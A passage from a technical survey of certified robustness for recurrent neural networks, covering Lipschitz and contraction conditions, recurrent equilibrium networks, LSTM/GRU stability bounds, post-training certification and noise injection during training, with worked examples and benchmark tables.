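which is never negative. It is zero when Δh = Δx/(1−a), the offset that the state settles at if the input error stays constant. A constant error is therefore the worst case, and over long sequences no smaller L would be valid. The bound is 10 for a = 0.9, 100 for a = 0.99 and 1000 for a = 0.999.

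A bound that holds for every sequence length can be loose for a particular length. Over the 784 steps of an MNIST image, the gain to all outputs is about 500 at a = 1, so the bound of 1000 at a = 0.999 is at least twice the actual gain. The bound is looser still for a classifier that uses only its last output. At a = 0.99, the gain to that output is 7.1, while the bound is 100.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer object that a ratio taken over the whole output sequence can understate how sensitive one output is, because the denominator includes later input changes that cannot affect that output. This can happen for a particular pair of sequences, but not for the gain, because the gain is the maximum over all pairs, including those with no later input changes.

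### Slope limits as a matrix inequality

Revay and colleagues treat a recurrent network as a linear system connected in a loop with its nonlinearity:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B w(t) + G x(t),  w(t) = φ(v(t)),  v(t) = C h(t) + K x(t) + b

The output is a linear combination of h, w and x. Setting A and G to zero and B to the identity gives the standard network. The Euler version of the Lipschitz recurrent unit is another special case, with I + ηA in place of A and ηI in place of B.

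Only φ is nonlinear, and for tanh or ReLU its slope always lies between 0 and 1. If the argument of unit i changes by Δv_i, its output therefore changes by Δw_i = s·Δv_i for some s in that range, which implies

Δw_i · (Δv_i − Δw_i) ≥ 0

The proof uses no other property of the nonlinearity. It looks for a matrix P and a positive multiplier λ_i for each unit such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − [V(t+1) − V(t)] ≥ 2 Σ λ_i Δw_i (Δv_i − Δw_i)

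for all vectors Δh, Δw and Δx, including combinations that the network could never produce. On real trajectories the right-hand side is at least zero, so the dissipation inequality follows. Both sides are quadratic in the three vectors, and the inequality holds everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For fixed weights this matrix is linear in P, the λ_i and L². Control theorists call such a condition a linear matrix inequality, and standard solvers can find the unknowns.

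A one-unit network without input shows what the multiplier contributes. Let

h(t+1) = 0.9·h(t) − 1.5·φ(h(t))

Adding the sizes of the two terms would allow a difference to grow by a factor of 2.4. With V = Δh² and λ = 1.35, the product ΔhΔw cancels:

V(t+1) − V(t) + 2.7·Δw(Δh − Δw) = −0.19·Δh² − 0.45·Δw²

The term with the multiplier is never negative, so V falls by at least 19 per cent per step, and the network is contracting with ρ = 0.9. The sum of the sizes does not show this contraction because it leaves out the fact that φ can only increase, which means the nonlinear term always opposes the linear one.

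### Weights that cannot violate the inequality

During training the weights are unknown too, and the condition contains products of the weights with P and the multipliers. The set of stable weights is also not convex, so a straight path between two stable networks can pass through unstable ones. For example, the matrices with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (2, 0.5) are both stable, but as Manchester and colleagues point out, their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25.

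Revay and colleagues avoided the products by writing the recurrence redundantly, with an extra invertible matrix E in front of the next state. In the scalar linear case this is e·h(t+1) = f·h(t), so that a = f/e, and the stability condition becomes

p·(2e − p) > f²

The left side is at most e² for every p, so the condition implies |a| < 1. Conversely, every stable a satisfies it with p = e. The permitted triples (e, f, p) form a convex set, so the average of any two is also permitted. The same method applies to the full network, with or without a prescribed gain limit. If no limit is prescribed, the resulting set of models includes every stable linear system and the earlier convex families of stable recurrent networks. Prescribing a limit restricts the linear systems in the set to those whose gain is within it.

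The 2020 method stays inside this set by adding to the loss a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary, and by shortening any training step that would cross it. In a test with ten-dimensional states, a pass through the training data took 37.6 seconds with this method, compared with 18.7 for an LSTM and 10.1 for a standard network.

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) removes the boundary. Any matrix of the form XᵀX + εI, with a small positive ε, is positive definite, so the method trains X without constraints, computes H = XᵀX + εI, and reads the weights off the blocks of H. In the scalar case, e = (H₁₁ + H₂₂)/2 and f = H₂₁. If X has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then H is close to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), which gives e ≈ 3, f = 2 and a ≈ 0.67. Every choice of X gives a stable network, because positive definiteness forces |H₂₁| below √(H₁₁H₂₂),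 which never exceeds e. For a prescribed gain, the method adds terms to H that depend on L and on the input and output weights. Ordinary optimizers such as Adam then work without modification.

The 2021 networks also have a richer nonlinearity. The vector w(t) appears on both sides of its own equation,

w(t) = φ(D w(t) + C h(t) + K x(t) + b)

and the network solves this equation at every step, hence "equilibrium". A suitable D reproduces a feedforward network of any depth inside one time step. If D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, the network can compute the entries of w one after another without an iterative solver. Revay and colleagues call this version acyclic.

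### Prediction error as the gain tightens

The main test of the equilibrium networks used vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft. A shaker on one wing excited the structure, three accelerometers recorded its motion, and the networks had to predict the accelerations from the shaker signal. Four of seven recordings, each with 73,728 samples, served for training and three for testing. Every network had about 118,000 parameters. Revay and colleagues measured sensitivity by gradient ascent, searching for the pair of input sequences with the largest ratio of output difference to input difference. The true gain lies between this measured value and the prescribed bound. For the acyclic networks they obtained:

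| Prescribed gain | Measured sensitivity | Relative prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| none (contracting only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |

The first reductions in sensitivity add much less error than the later ones. Going from no prescribed gain to a gain of 40 cuts the measured sensitivity by 60 per cent and adds four percentage points of error, while going from 40 to 10 adds another ten points. The bound is also tighter at the stricter settings. The measured sensitivity reaches 88 to 92 per cent of the bound for prescribed gains of 10 to 40, but only 61 per cent for a gain of 100. Networks with a full matrix D did slightly worse at every setting than those with the simpler acyclic form.

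Some of the added error is probably unavoidable, because limiting a model's gain can restrict correct behaviour as well as spurious sensitivity. A vibrating structure amplifies forces near its resonant frequencies. If its gain at some frequency were 60, a model limited to a gain of 10 could reproduce at most a sixth of the response there.

Networks without a guarantee were far more sensitive. Under an adversarial input change of length at most 0.05, a standard recurrent network reached a gain of 980 and an LSTM 290, while two equilibrium networks with prescribed bounds reached 37 and 8.6. Contraction alone removed most of the excess sensitivity without reducing accuracy, and the contracting equilibrium network without a prescribed gain predicted slightly better than the LSTM. When both designs were constrained only to be contracting, the 2020 design had an error of 24 per cent on the same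 data, against 16 per cent for the equilibrium network.

On a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with strong internal noise, the equilibrium networks were typically about 1 per cent as sensitive as the standard network. Both benchmarks measure prediction accuracy on clean or ordinarily noisy recordings and use a separate search to estimate sensitivity. Neither measures prediction accuracy under attack.

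In the 2020 experiment, Revay and colleagues simulated four carts joined by springs and dampers, and trained networks to predict the position of the last cart from the force on the first. The training forces had a standard deviation of 3 newtons. When test forces were weaker or stronger than that, the errors of the LSTM and the standard network rose much faster than those of any stable model. At the training strength, the LSTM and the contracting robust network had similar errors, but the LSTM's measured sensitivity was much larger.

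For control, the evidence concerns contraction rather than a prescribed gain. In one example from the 2021 paper, an equilibrium network estimated the state of a simulated reaction-diffusion process at 51 points from one measurement in the middle. It started from a wrong estimate and converged to the true state, while a plain simulation started from the same estimate did not. In another example, a contracting network corrected a linear system under step disturbances while keeping its control signal within ±5. It could react strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones, which a linear controller cannot do. Neither example varied the gain, so they do not show whether the trade-off in the table also occurs in control.

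### Faster networks with the same guarantees

Solving for w(t) at every step is slow, and the acyclic version's row-by-row method runs poorly on graphics processors because each row must be computed after the one before. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets D to zero and replaces the simple function φ with a feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Several ways to build such networks already existed.

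The stability argument also becomes simpler. Suppose the linear part, which turns w into v, has a gain below 1. The linear part then shrinks any difference in w, and the feedforward network cannot enlarge it again, so the difference gets smaller with each trip around the loop and dies out. This small-gain condition is less restrictive than it looks, because training adjusts both parts together and can rescale the signals between them to meet it.

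The design needs fewer parameters for the same number of units. A feedforward network with four layers has roughly a quarter as many weights as an equilibrium layer with as many units, or twice as many units for the same number of weights. On one graphics processor, Barbara and colleagues measured these times:

| Task | Equilibrium network | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration, per step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
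| State estimation, per step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
| Feedback control, per step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
| MNIST in shuffled pixel order, per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 colour images, per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

Accuracy was similar on most tasks, though R2DN did slightly worse on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10, and better at state estimation. All these networks were contracting but had no prescribed gain, so the image results do not measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose under a tight bound. The gain-bounded version also omits the direct linear path from input to output, and Barbara and colleagues expect this omission to limit the network when the bound is small.

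### How many weights the conditions admit

A condition that rejects harmless networks costs accuracy for no benefit. Gokhale and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of recurrent matrices that guarantees contraction for every nonlinearity with slopes between 0 and 1. They studied the continuous-time network

dh/dt = −h + φ(W h + U x)

as well as its discrete counterpart. Apart from the bias, the continuous network is the Lipschitz recurrent unit with A = −I.

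A continuous-time network with a single unit contracts whenever the recurrent weight w is below 1, even at w = −5, because a strongly negative weight pulls the state back harder. Case (a) of Theorem 1 would require |w| < 1. A test that allows the nonlinearity to have slopes between −1 and 1, as some earlier work did, also rejects w = −5, because with a decreasing nonlinearity this weight would push the state away. The discrete network h(t+1) = φ(w·h(t)) needs |w| < 1, and Gokhale and colleagues prove more generally that every matrix satisfying their discrete condition also satisfies the continuous one.

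They also give a formula that produces all matrices meeting the continuous condition with contraction rate c, meaning that differences shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct) in a weighted distance. For one unit the formula reduces to

w = 2√(1−c)·s·z − z²

where s may be anything from −1 to 1 and z any positive number. Completing the square shows that w never exceeds 1 − c, and suitable choices of s and z reach every value up to that limit. The formula therefore covers exactly the right weights in this case.

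For larger networks, Gokhale and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient, and that it gives the best known contraction rate when W is symmetric. A weaker standard stability test, based on the symmetric part of W − I, is not enough to guarantee contraction. The matrix W with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), a scaled rotation, passes that test, but the network does not contract in any fixed weighted distance because different combinations of slopes stretch different directions. Case (b) of Theorem 1 fails under changing inputs for the same reason.

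In their image experiments, the network runs to equilibrium on one still image instead of reading a sequence. It reached 78.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, using 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0 per cent for an earlier equilibrium model with 172,000. The iteration still contracts for each image, but because the new network's recurrent matrix depends on the image, there is no longer a single guaranteed Lipschitz constant from image to output. The gain in accuracy therefore came partly from dropping the kind of bound that certifies robustness.

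### A lower bound on sensitivity

A network can meet any upper bound on its gain by ignoring its input. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, rule this out with a bound on each side:

μ·‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖ ≤ ν·‖Δx‖

Here the norms cover whole sequences, and the input and output have the same dimension. The lower bound allows the input to be reconstructed from the output. Zhang and colleagues restrict an equilibrium network so that, for an input difference Δx, the output difference lies within (ν−μ)/2·‖Δx‖ of (μ+ν)/2·Δx. Vectors in this ball have lengths between μ‖Δx‖ and ν‖Δx‖, which gives both bounds. This restriction also excludes rotations and reflections, so the full model alternates the restricted networks with orthogonal layers. Zhang and colleagues prove that each restricted network has an inverse that is also a contracting equilibrium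 network.

They tested a four-layer model with μ = 0.1 and ν = 5 on the carts and springs. It predicted the last cart's position somewhat less accurately than a contracting network without the lower bound, but it could recover the force on the first cart from a noisy record of the last cart.

The theoretical guarantee for this recovery is weak. The bound allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of ν/μ = 50, and with the published constants, an initial-state error of 0.1 can add about 45 to the reconstruction error. The bound therefore allows a perturbation of length 1 to cause a reconstruction error of length 95. A force with a standard deviation of 3 newtons over 1,000 samples has about the same length, so if the signals were not rescaled, the error could be as large as the force without exceeding the bound. Adversarial search found only errors below the bound.

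The lower bound does not guarantee long memory either. A network that copies each input to the output satisfies it with μ = ν = 1 and needs no hidden state. For a classifier that must recall its first pixel at the last step, the relevant lower bound would concern the final hidden state, and that bound shrinks with every step in a contracting network.

### Conditions for LSTM and GRU networks

LSTM and GRU networks multiply signals by gates that depend on the state, so they do not have the form of a linear system in a loop with a fixed nonlinearity. Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite separate stability conditions by Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini for the GRU and by Terzi and colleagues for the LSTM. These conditions concern incremental input-to-state stability, which requires two trajectories to approach each other up to an error set by the difference between their inputs. Sufficient conditions of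 this type follow directly from the update equations.

The GRU computes

h(t+1) = z∘h(t) + (1−z)∘r,  r = tanh(W_r x + U_r(f∘h) + b_r)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The update gate z and the reset gate f are logistic functions of the input and the state, with recurrent matrices U_z and U_f. Suppose the inputs are bounded and every entry of the state starts between −1 and 1, where the update keeps it. Let z̄ and f̄ be the largest values the gates can then take. Measure the difference between two states by its largest entry, d, and a matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values, written ‖·‖∞. Under the same input, three effects contribute to the next difference:

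- the part of the old state that the gate keeps, at most z·d;
- the change in the new candidate r, at most (1−z)·k·d, with k = ‖U_r‖∞·(f̄ + ‖U_f‖∞/4);
- the change in the gate itself, at most ½‖U_z‖∞·d, since the logistic slope is at most 1/4 and h and r differ by at most 2.

The network therefore contracts if

k + ‖U_z‖∞ / (2(1 − z̄)) < 1

The GRU has a long memory because its update gate can come close to 1, but this also makes the condition hard to meet. With z̄ = 0.9 and ‖U_z‖∞ = 0.1, k must be below 0.5. If the bracket in k equals 1, the entries in each row of U_r must have an average absolute value below 0.004 in a network with 128 units.

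An LSTM is stricter still. It carries a separate memory cell, c(t+1) = f∘c(t) + i∘g, and reads its hidden state out through a third gate, h(t+1) = o∘tanh(c(t+1)). Here f is the forget gate, i the input gate and g a tanh candidate. The same accounting, now for the differences in c and h together, gives

ō·α < (1 − f̄)(1 − ‖U_o‖∞/4)

with α = ‖U_f‖∞·c̄/4 + ī·‖U_g‖∞ + ‖U_i‖∞/4. A bar again marks a largest possible value, and the cell can reach c̄ = ī/(1−f̄). The factor 1 − f̄ enters twice, because a slowly forgetting cell holds errors longer and also grows larger, which magnifies any change in the forget gate. If f̄ is 0.99 and the other gates can open fully, the row sums of U_f must be below 0.0004 even when all other recurrent weights are zero.

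Both conditions assume that the worst gate values occur at every step. A trained LSTM that violates them may still behave stably on real data, but the conditions then offer no guarantee.

### Bounding a network after training

Many networks in use were trained without any of these constraints. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a feedforward network, as Manchester and colleagues note, so practical methods compute an upper bound instead.

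The Lipschitz bound that takes the least computation is the product of the norms of the weight matrices along the path from input to output. For recurrent networks, this bound is often too large to be useful. The tanh network whose W has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) contracts in a suitably weighted distance, yet the norm of W is 2.06, and over 783 steps the product of norms is about 10^246. The bound is informative when training keeps it small. *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for a process-control network by scaling every weight matrix to a norm just below 1.

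Linear-bound propagation bounds a network's output for inputs near a given one. It encloses each nonlinearity between two straight lines over the range of values it can receive, and carries these bounds from layer to layer. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) applied this to recurrent networks, including LSTMs, in *POPQORN*.

The lines fit the curve less closely as the perturbation grows. If the argument v of a tanh unit can vary between −0.1 and 0.1, two parallel lines 0.0013 apart enclose the curve. If v can vary between −1 and 1, lines with the slope of tanh at the ends of the range are 0.68 apart. In a recurrent network, a wide gap at one step widens the range at the next, which widens the gap again. The method can therefore certify small perturbations tightly but fail abruptly as the perturbations grow or the sequence lengthens. The calculation must also be repeated for each input, whereas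 a Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's method, RNN-SDP, computes a Lipschitz bound for a sequence of fixed length. It unrolls the network into a feedforward network with one layer per time step and stacks all inputs and hidden states into one long vector. It represents the slope limits with multipliers, as in the robust networks, and uses a semidefinite program (which optimizes a linear quantity under linear matrix inequalities) to find the smallest L² for which the combined inequality holds.

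To test it, they trained 100 standard tanh networks to predict the water levels in three simulated tanks from the inflows. The data consisted of 1,000 sequences of 100 steps. A penalty on the norm of W kept the recurrence stable, and training did not stop until that norm was below 1. They compared the certified bound with the largest sensitivity that gradient ascent found from five starting points. The bound was less than 1 per cent higher for one-step sequences and about 30 per cent higher for long ones. They attribute the growing gap to accumulated looseness in the bound, although an incomplete search would also widen the gap.

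Sampling ten million random input pairs gave much lower estimates than gradient ascent, especially for long sequences, where a random perturbation rarely points in the harmful direction. Restricting the inputs to their normalized range tightened the certified bound by only 1.1 per cent on average, because tanh is steepest near zero, well inside that range, so the restriction excludes few of the most sensitive cases. Every network tested had a W with norm below 1, so the experiment does not show how tight the method's bound is for networks that expand some directions before contracting.

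### Errors in the initial state

The bounds in the tank experiment fell as the sequences grew longer, because Hamelbeck and Schiffer count an error in the initial hidden state as part of the perturbation. For example, if h(t+1) = 0.8·h(t) + 0.3·x(t), the gain from the initial state and the input together is √(0.8² + 0.3²), or 0.85, after one step. A bound that assumed no error in the initial state would miss this larger gain. After many steps, the initial state has almost no influence, and the gain falls to about 0.50.

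The difference matters most in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly restarts its model from an estimate of the current state, simulates a short stretch of the future and chooses an action. The model restarts before the effect of a wrong estimate can fade.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer write that the framework of Revay and colleagues does not account for initialization. The dissipation inequality limits the effect of an initial error through the term V(0), but the prescribed gain omits this term. For the scalar network with a = 0.9, V(0) is ten times the squared initial error, so an initial error of 0.1 adds an output error of total length at most 0.32 over the whole run. The actual length is 0.23. Reporting P along with L therefore gives a bound on the effects of both initial errors and input perturbations.

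### Why certification stays small

The stacked vector in RNN-SDP has an entry for every input and every hidden unit at every step. For a network with 128 units that reads an MNIST image pixel by pixel, the vector has 784 + 128 × 785 = 101,264 entries. The matrix in the semidefinite program has a row and a column for each of these, so it has about five billion distinct entries and would take about 40 gigabytes to store in full. Most entries are zero because the constraints link only neighbouring steps, so a specialized solver could handle larger problems than a general one. To bound the output at every step, not just the last, the method has to solve a separate program for each sequence length.

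For the same network, the matrix in the dissipation inequality has only 257 rows: 128 for the state, 128 for the nonlinearity and one for the input. Its size does not depend on the length of the sequence, because the same P must be used at every step. This method works only if the network contracts, and a network trained without constraints for long memory may not. The remaining option for such a network is a finite-length certificate, which takes more computation for the long sequences that make long memory necessary.

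## Hidden-state noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Adding noise to the hidden state during training requires no matrix inequality and very little extra computation. It doesn't guarantee stability, but it usually raises the training loss of a network that amplifies small errors, so training tends to move away from such networks. Lim and colleagues derived a formula for what the noise penalizes, and it contains the same products of state Jacobians that carry an input error to the output.

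### The noisy recurrence

The Noisy RNN adds random motion to a hidden state that would otherwise change at the rate f(h, x):

dh = f(h, x) dt + S(h, x) dB

Here B is Brownian motion, a random path whose movements over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian, with a variance equal to the length of the interval. In the experiments, f is the rate of the Lipschitz RNN, Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b). The matrix S sets the size of the noise:

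S = s₁I + s₂ diag(f)

The additive part, s₁, is the same for every unit. The multiplicative part, s₂, is proportional to how fast the unit is changing.

The Euler–Maruyama method turns this equation into a recurrence with step size η:

h(t+1) = h(t) + η f + √η S ξ(t)

Each ξ(t) is a new vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The noise is multiplied by √η because variances add. Over n steps, additive noise builds up a variance of s₁²nη, which depends only on the total time nη. If the factor were η instead, the noise would vanish as the steps became finer.

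For digit classification, Lim and colleagues used η = 0.01, s₂ = 0.02 and s₁ = 0.02 or 0.05. With s₁ = 0.05, the additive noise in each unit has a standard deviation of 0.005 at every step. Over 784 steps, it adds up to a standard deviation of 0.14 in a network that neither amplifies nor damps it. Although s₂ is only 0.02, the multiplicative noise randomly changes each unit's step by about 20 per cent, because s₂√η is a fifth of η. All the noisy networks in the experiments used both kinds of noise, so the results do not show which kind matters more.

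At test time both noise levels are zero, and the network is an ordinary Lipschitz RNN. Whether a network performs well without the noise depends on where the noise was injected during training. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, trained networks with noise either inside or outside the activation function. On several tasks, including computing a sine, networks with noise inside made the smallest errors when the test noise was close to the training noise. On the sine task, networks with noise outside did best with no test noise.

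Noise added inside an activation function such as ReLU, max(0, z), biases its output. If z = 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average output is 0.2. Removing the noise after training changes the output to 0, but the output weights have adapted to 0.2. The Noisy RNN instead adds its noise outside the tanh. Eckstein and Srinivasan also found that the preference for noise disappeared when the training noise was very low.

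### From noisy inputs to unbiased noise

The idea that noise acts as a penalty is older than its use in recurrent networks. Take a network g with one input x, a target c and a squared loss, and add noise of variance s² to the input. For small s, the average loss is approximately

½(g(x) − c)² + ½s²[g′(x)² + (g(x) − c)·g″(x)]

The term g′² penalizes steepness. The second-derivative term has no lower bound, so minimizing the whole expression directly can fail. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that training can omit the second-derivative term. Near the minimum, g(x) nearly equals the average target for that input, so positive and negative errors cancel and the term nearly vanishes. This leaves only a penalty on first derivatives, which can be minimized directly along with the error instead of adding noise.

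In *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, Jim, Horne and Giles (1994) added noise to the weights of recurrent networks. They compared additive with multiplicative noise, and noise redrawn at every time step with noise redrawn once per string. They predicted from their analysis that additive noise at every step would work best, and found the same in simulations on a small formal language.

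Dieng, Ranganath and colleagues (2018), in *Noisin*, moved the noise to the hidden state and required it to be unbiased. The strong form of this condition requires the expected noisy state at each step, given the previous noisy state, to equal the state of the noise-free network. The weak form requires only that the expected next state equal the ordinary update of the current noisy state. Adding noise with mean 0 after the update satisfies the weak form, as does multiplying by noise with mean 1, so the Noisy RNN satisfies it too. Dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training, does not satisfy it when applied inside a nonlinearity.

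Dieng and colleagues proved that, under the strong condition, the noise adds a nonnegative penalty. To second order, this penalty is half the variance of the output scores, weighted by the curvature of the loss. But the strong condition holds only if noise in one state does not affect the expected value of the next, for example when the noise enters at the last layer and never feeds back into the recurrence. The penalty then contains no products of state Jacobians.

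The Noisin algorithm feeds the noisy state back, so only the weak condition holds. For example, suppose the update is tanh(2h) and noise moves a state of 0.5 to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average next state is then 0.48, compared with 0.76 without noise. The proof for this weak case also assumes that a recurrent network generated the data.

The noise in the Noisin experiments was also far from small. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, Dieng and colleagues used multiplicative Gaussian noise with a spread of 1.10 around a mean of 1, enough to reverse a unit's sign about 18 per cent of the time. This noise reduced the perplexity of an LSTM with two layers of 650 units from 109 to 71.8, compared with 77.0 for dropout. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual next word. Multiplicative noise always beat additive noise in these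 experiments, contrary to the earlier prediction for weight noise. These results are about overfitting on clean text and do not measure robustness to perturbed inputs.

### The average loss under small noise

Theorem 1 of Lim and colleagues covers noise that does return to the recurrence. Each step multiplies the existing deviation from the noise-free state by the state Jacobian and adds new noise. To first order, the deviation of the final state after T steps is therefore

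√η Σ Φ(t) S(t) ξ(t), with Φ(t) = J(T−1) ⋯ J(t+1)

The average of this sum is zero, so it has no first-order effect on the average loss. Its spread does have an effect if the loss is curved. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the final hidden state, describes this curvature. The theorem states that, apart from terms of third order in the noise level,

average noisy loss = ordinary loss + ½(R + Q)

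R = η Σ tr(S(t)ᵀ Φ(t)ᵀ H Φ(t) S(t))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S(t) gives the noise its size at step t, Φ(t) carries it to the end of the sequence, and H determines how much the resulting spread costs. R is never negative if the loss is a convex function of the final state. This is true of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinearity, which includes tanh but not ReLU.

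Q is the effect on the loss of a shift in the average hidden state. Because tanh is curved, applying it to noisy states and averaging the results gives a different state than applying it to the noiseless state. Later Jacobians carry this shift to the final state, where the slope of the loss determines whether the shift raises or lowers the loss, so Q can be positive or negative.

Suppose the noisy state before a final tanh step has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The noise lowers the average output by 0.007. With a squared loss, the output's spread adds 0.006 to the average loss, while the shift in the average output changes the loss by 0.007 times the prediction error. The shift's effect is about an eighth of the spread's when the error is 0.1, and is negligible when the error is 0.01.

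Q is zero when f is linear in the state and the noise is additive, and it is small when f is nearly linear. Lim and colleagues also argue that Q is negligible for small steps, since Q is at most of order η² and R is of order η. These orders hold for a fixed number of steps. R sums about T terms of size η and Q sums about T² terms of size η², so the ratio of Q to R is of order Tη. For the digit networks, Tη is 7.84, so step size alone doesn't justify ignoring Q. In the continuous-time version of the theorem by Lim and colleagues, both terms are integrals that remain as η goes to zero.

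The published discrete-time formula for Q also appears to contain a mistake. It calculates the shift at each step using noise from the whole sequence, including noise added after that step. The continuous-time formula correctly uses only earlier noise.

A good fit makes Q unimportant under a squared loss, but not necessarily under cross-entropy. With two classes, if q is the probability of the wrong class, the slope of the loss with respect to the score has size q and the curvature is q(1−q). As the classifier improves, both go to zero at the same rate, so Q does not become small relative to R.

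### A scalar network with noise

In the scalar linear network, Q is zero and the expansion is exact. Let

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + x(t) + s√η·ξ(t)

with the loss ½(h(T) − y)². The noise fades or grows at the same rate as the inputs, and the penalty is half the variance of the final state:

½R = ½s²η(1 + a² + a⁴ + ⋯ + a^(2T−2)) = ½s²η(1 − a^(2T))/(1 − a²)

At a = 1 the sum is simply T. This sum is the square of the network's gain for input perturbations of bounded total size. With s = 0.05, η = 0.01 and T = 784, the penalty is 0.0000125 times the squared gain:

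| a | Gain, perturbation of bounded total (l2) size | Noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.00007 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 0.0006 |
| 0.999 | 19.9 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.0098 |
| 1.01 | about 17,000 | about 3,700 |

The penalty is tiny for every a up to 1 and enormous just above 1, so it strongly discourages exponential growth but barely discourages long memory. Suppose the network must reproduce its first input, which has variance 1, after 783 steps with zero input. The average loss is then lowest when a is about 0.99999, and the network keeps 99 per cent of the first input, whereas a contraction factor of 0.99 would leave 0.04 per cent.

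The penalty applies to the average over many noisy runs. If the network with a = 1 has an error of 0.5 in its final state, the loss in a single run fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the penalty. Training has to average out these fluctuations over many examples and repetitions.

With additive noise, the penalty on a linear network can also shrink without the network becoming less sensitive to its input. Multiplying the input by 10 before it enters the network and dividing the output by 10 leaves the function from input to output unchanged, but it cuts the noise at the output to a tenth and makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Multiplicative noise prevents this because it grows with the signal. In the Lipschitz RNN, the tanh limits how far the input can drive the state, so scaling up the input does less to reduce the additive-noise penalty.

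### The link to the classification margin

Lim and colleagues connect the penalty to robustness through Theorem 2, the source of their certified radius for recurrent networks. They define the score o of a training example as √2 times the smallest lead, in probability, of the correct class over any other. The theorem guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every input change shorter than

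o / (C · η Σ sup ‖Φ(t)‖)

Here C is the norm of the output matrix times the largest norm of D(t)U, and "sup" is the largest value over all permitted inputs and the points between them. The proof writes the derivative of the class probabilities with respect to the input as a sum of terms containing Φ(t), bounds each term by its norm, and applies the resulting bound along the straight line from the clean to the perturbed input.

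One step in the proof treats a vector of length 2 as if its length were 1, which makes an intermediate bound off by a factor of 2. A later step uses 1 as the maximum slope of the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, although the slope is never more than ½. The two factors cancel, so the theorem holds as stated.

The same products Φ(t) appear in R and in the denominator of the radius, so Lim and colleagues conclude that noise favours classifiers with large margins. The argument is plausible, but it does not prove that a lower R means a larger radius, because R depends on the Jacobians along the noise-free trajectories of the training examples, while the radius depends on the Jacobians' largest norms over all inputs. The argument also requires Q to be negligible.

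The guaranteed radius is modest even when C and all the norms are 1. In that case, η Σ‖Φ(t)‖ is 7.84, and since o can't exceed √2, the radius is at most 0.18. Lim and colleagues note that shrinking the norms to enlarge the radius can make gradients vanish.

### Average sensitivity and the worst case

Noise penalizes average sensitivity near the training data, whereas a Lipschitz constraint limits the worst case everywhere. With additive noise and H equal to the identity, each term of R is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of Φ(t), which is the sum of its squared entries and measures the total squared amplification over all directions. A product that preserves length in all 128 directions therefore gets the same penalty as one that stretches a single direction by 11.3 and erases the other 127, since both have a squared Frobenius norm of about 128. However, the second product can amplify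 an error eleven times as much as the first.

The two measures are still related at a given training example, because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest amplification. A very small R therefore limits the worst case at that example, provided H is not close to zero in the relevant directions, but it gives no bound away from the training trajectories.

The single logistic unit with two stable resting points is an example. If every training sequence keeps the state close to one of these points, the Jacobian stays near 0.62 and the noise adds little to the loss. Near zero, however, the Jacobian is 1.25, so a contraction constraint would exclude this network, although the two resting points are useful for storing one bit. Noise injection allows the network, but the training loss would not reveal its sensitivity when an unusual input brings the state close to zero.

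The penalty also shrinks when the classifier is confident. With two classes, a final state h = 1 and an output weight v, the correct class leads by a score of v. The curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to h is v²q(1−q), where q is again the probability of the wrong class. Raising v from 2 to 10 multiplies the gain by five, but the curvature falls from 0.42 to 0.0045. The certified radius stays the same because the margin also grows fivefold. Training can therefore remove almost all of the penalty on this example without making the classifier's prediction any more robust.

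For these reasons a noise level can't serve as a certificate. Noise is flexible, though, because a network can keep a sensitive direction if doing so reduces the ordinary loss by more than the penalty. On perturbed digits, the networks trained with noise kept more of their accuracy than the same unit trained without it.

### Learned and structured noise

In these methods, someone has to choose the noise level. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, instead fed a random number into non-recurrent networks through trainable weights. To second order, this adds a penalty of ½σ²wᵀHw, where σ² is the variance of the random number, w holds its weights, and H is the curvature of the loss at that layer. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network less sensitive or by shrinking w, which reduces the noise. This helped preserve accuracy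 on clean inputs, and robustness improved most when the initial noise was almost strong enough to prevent learning.

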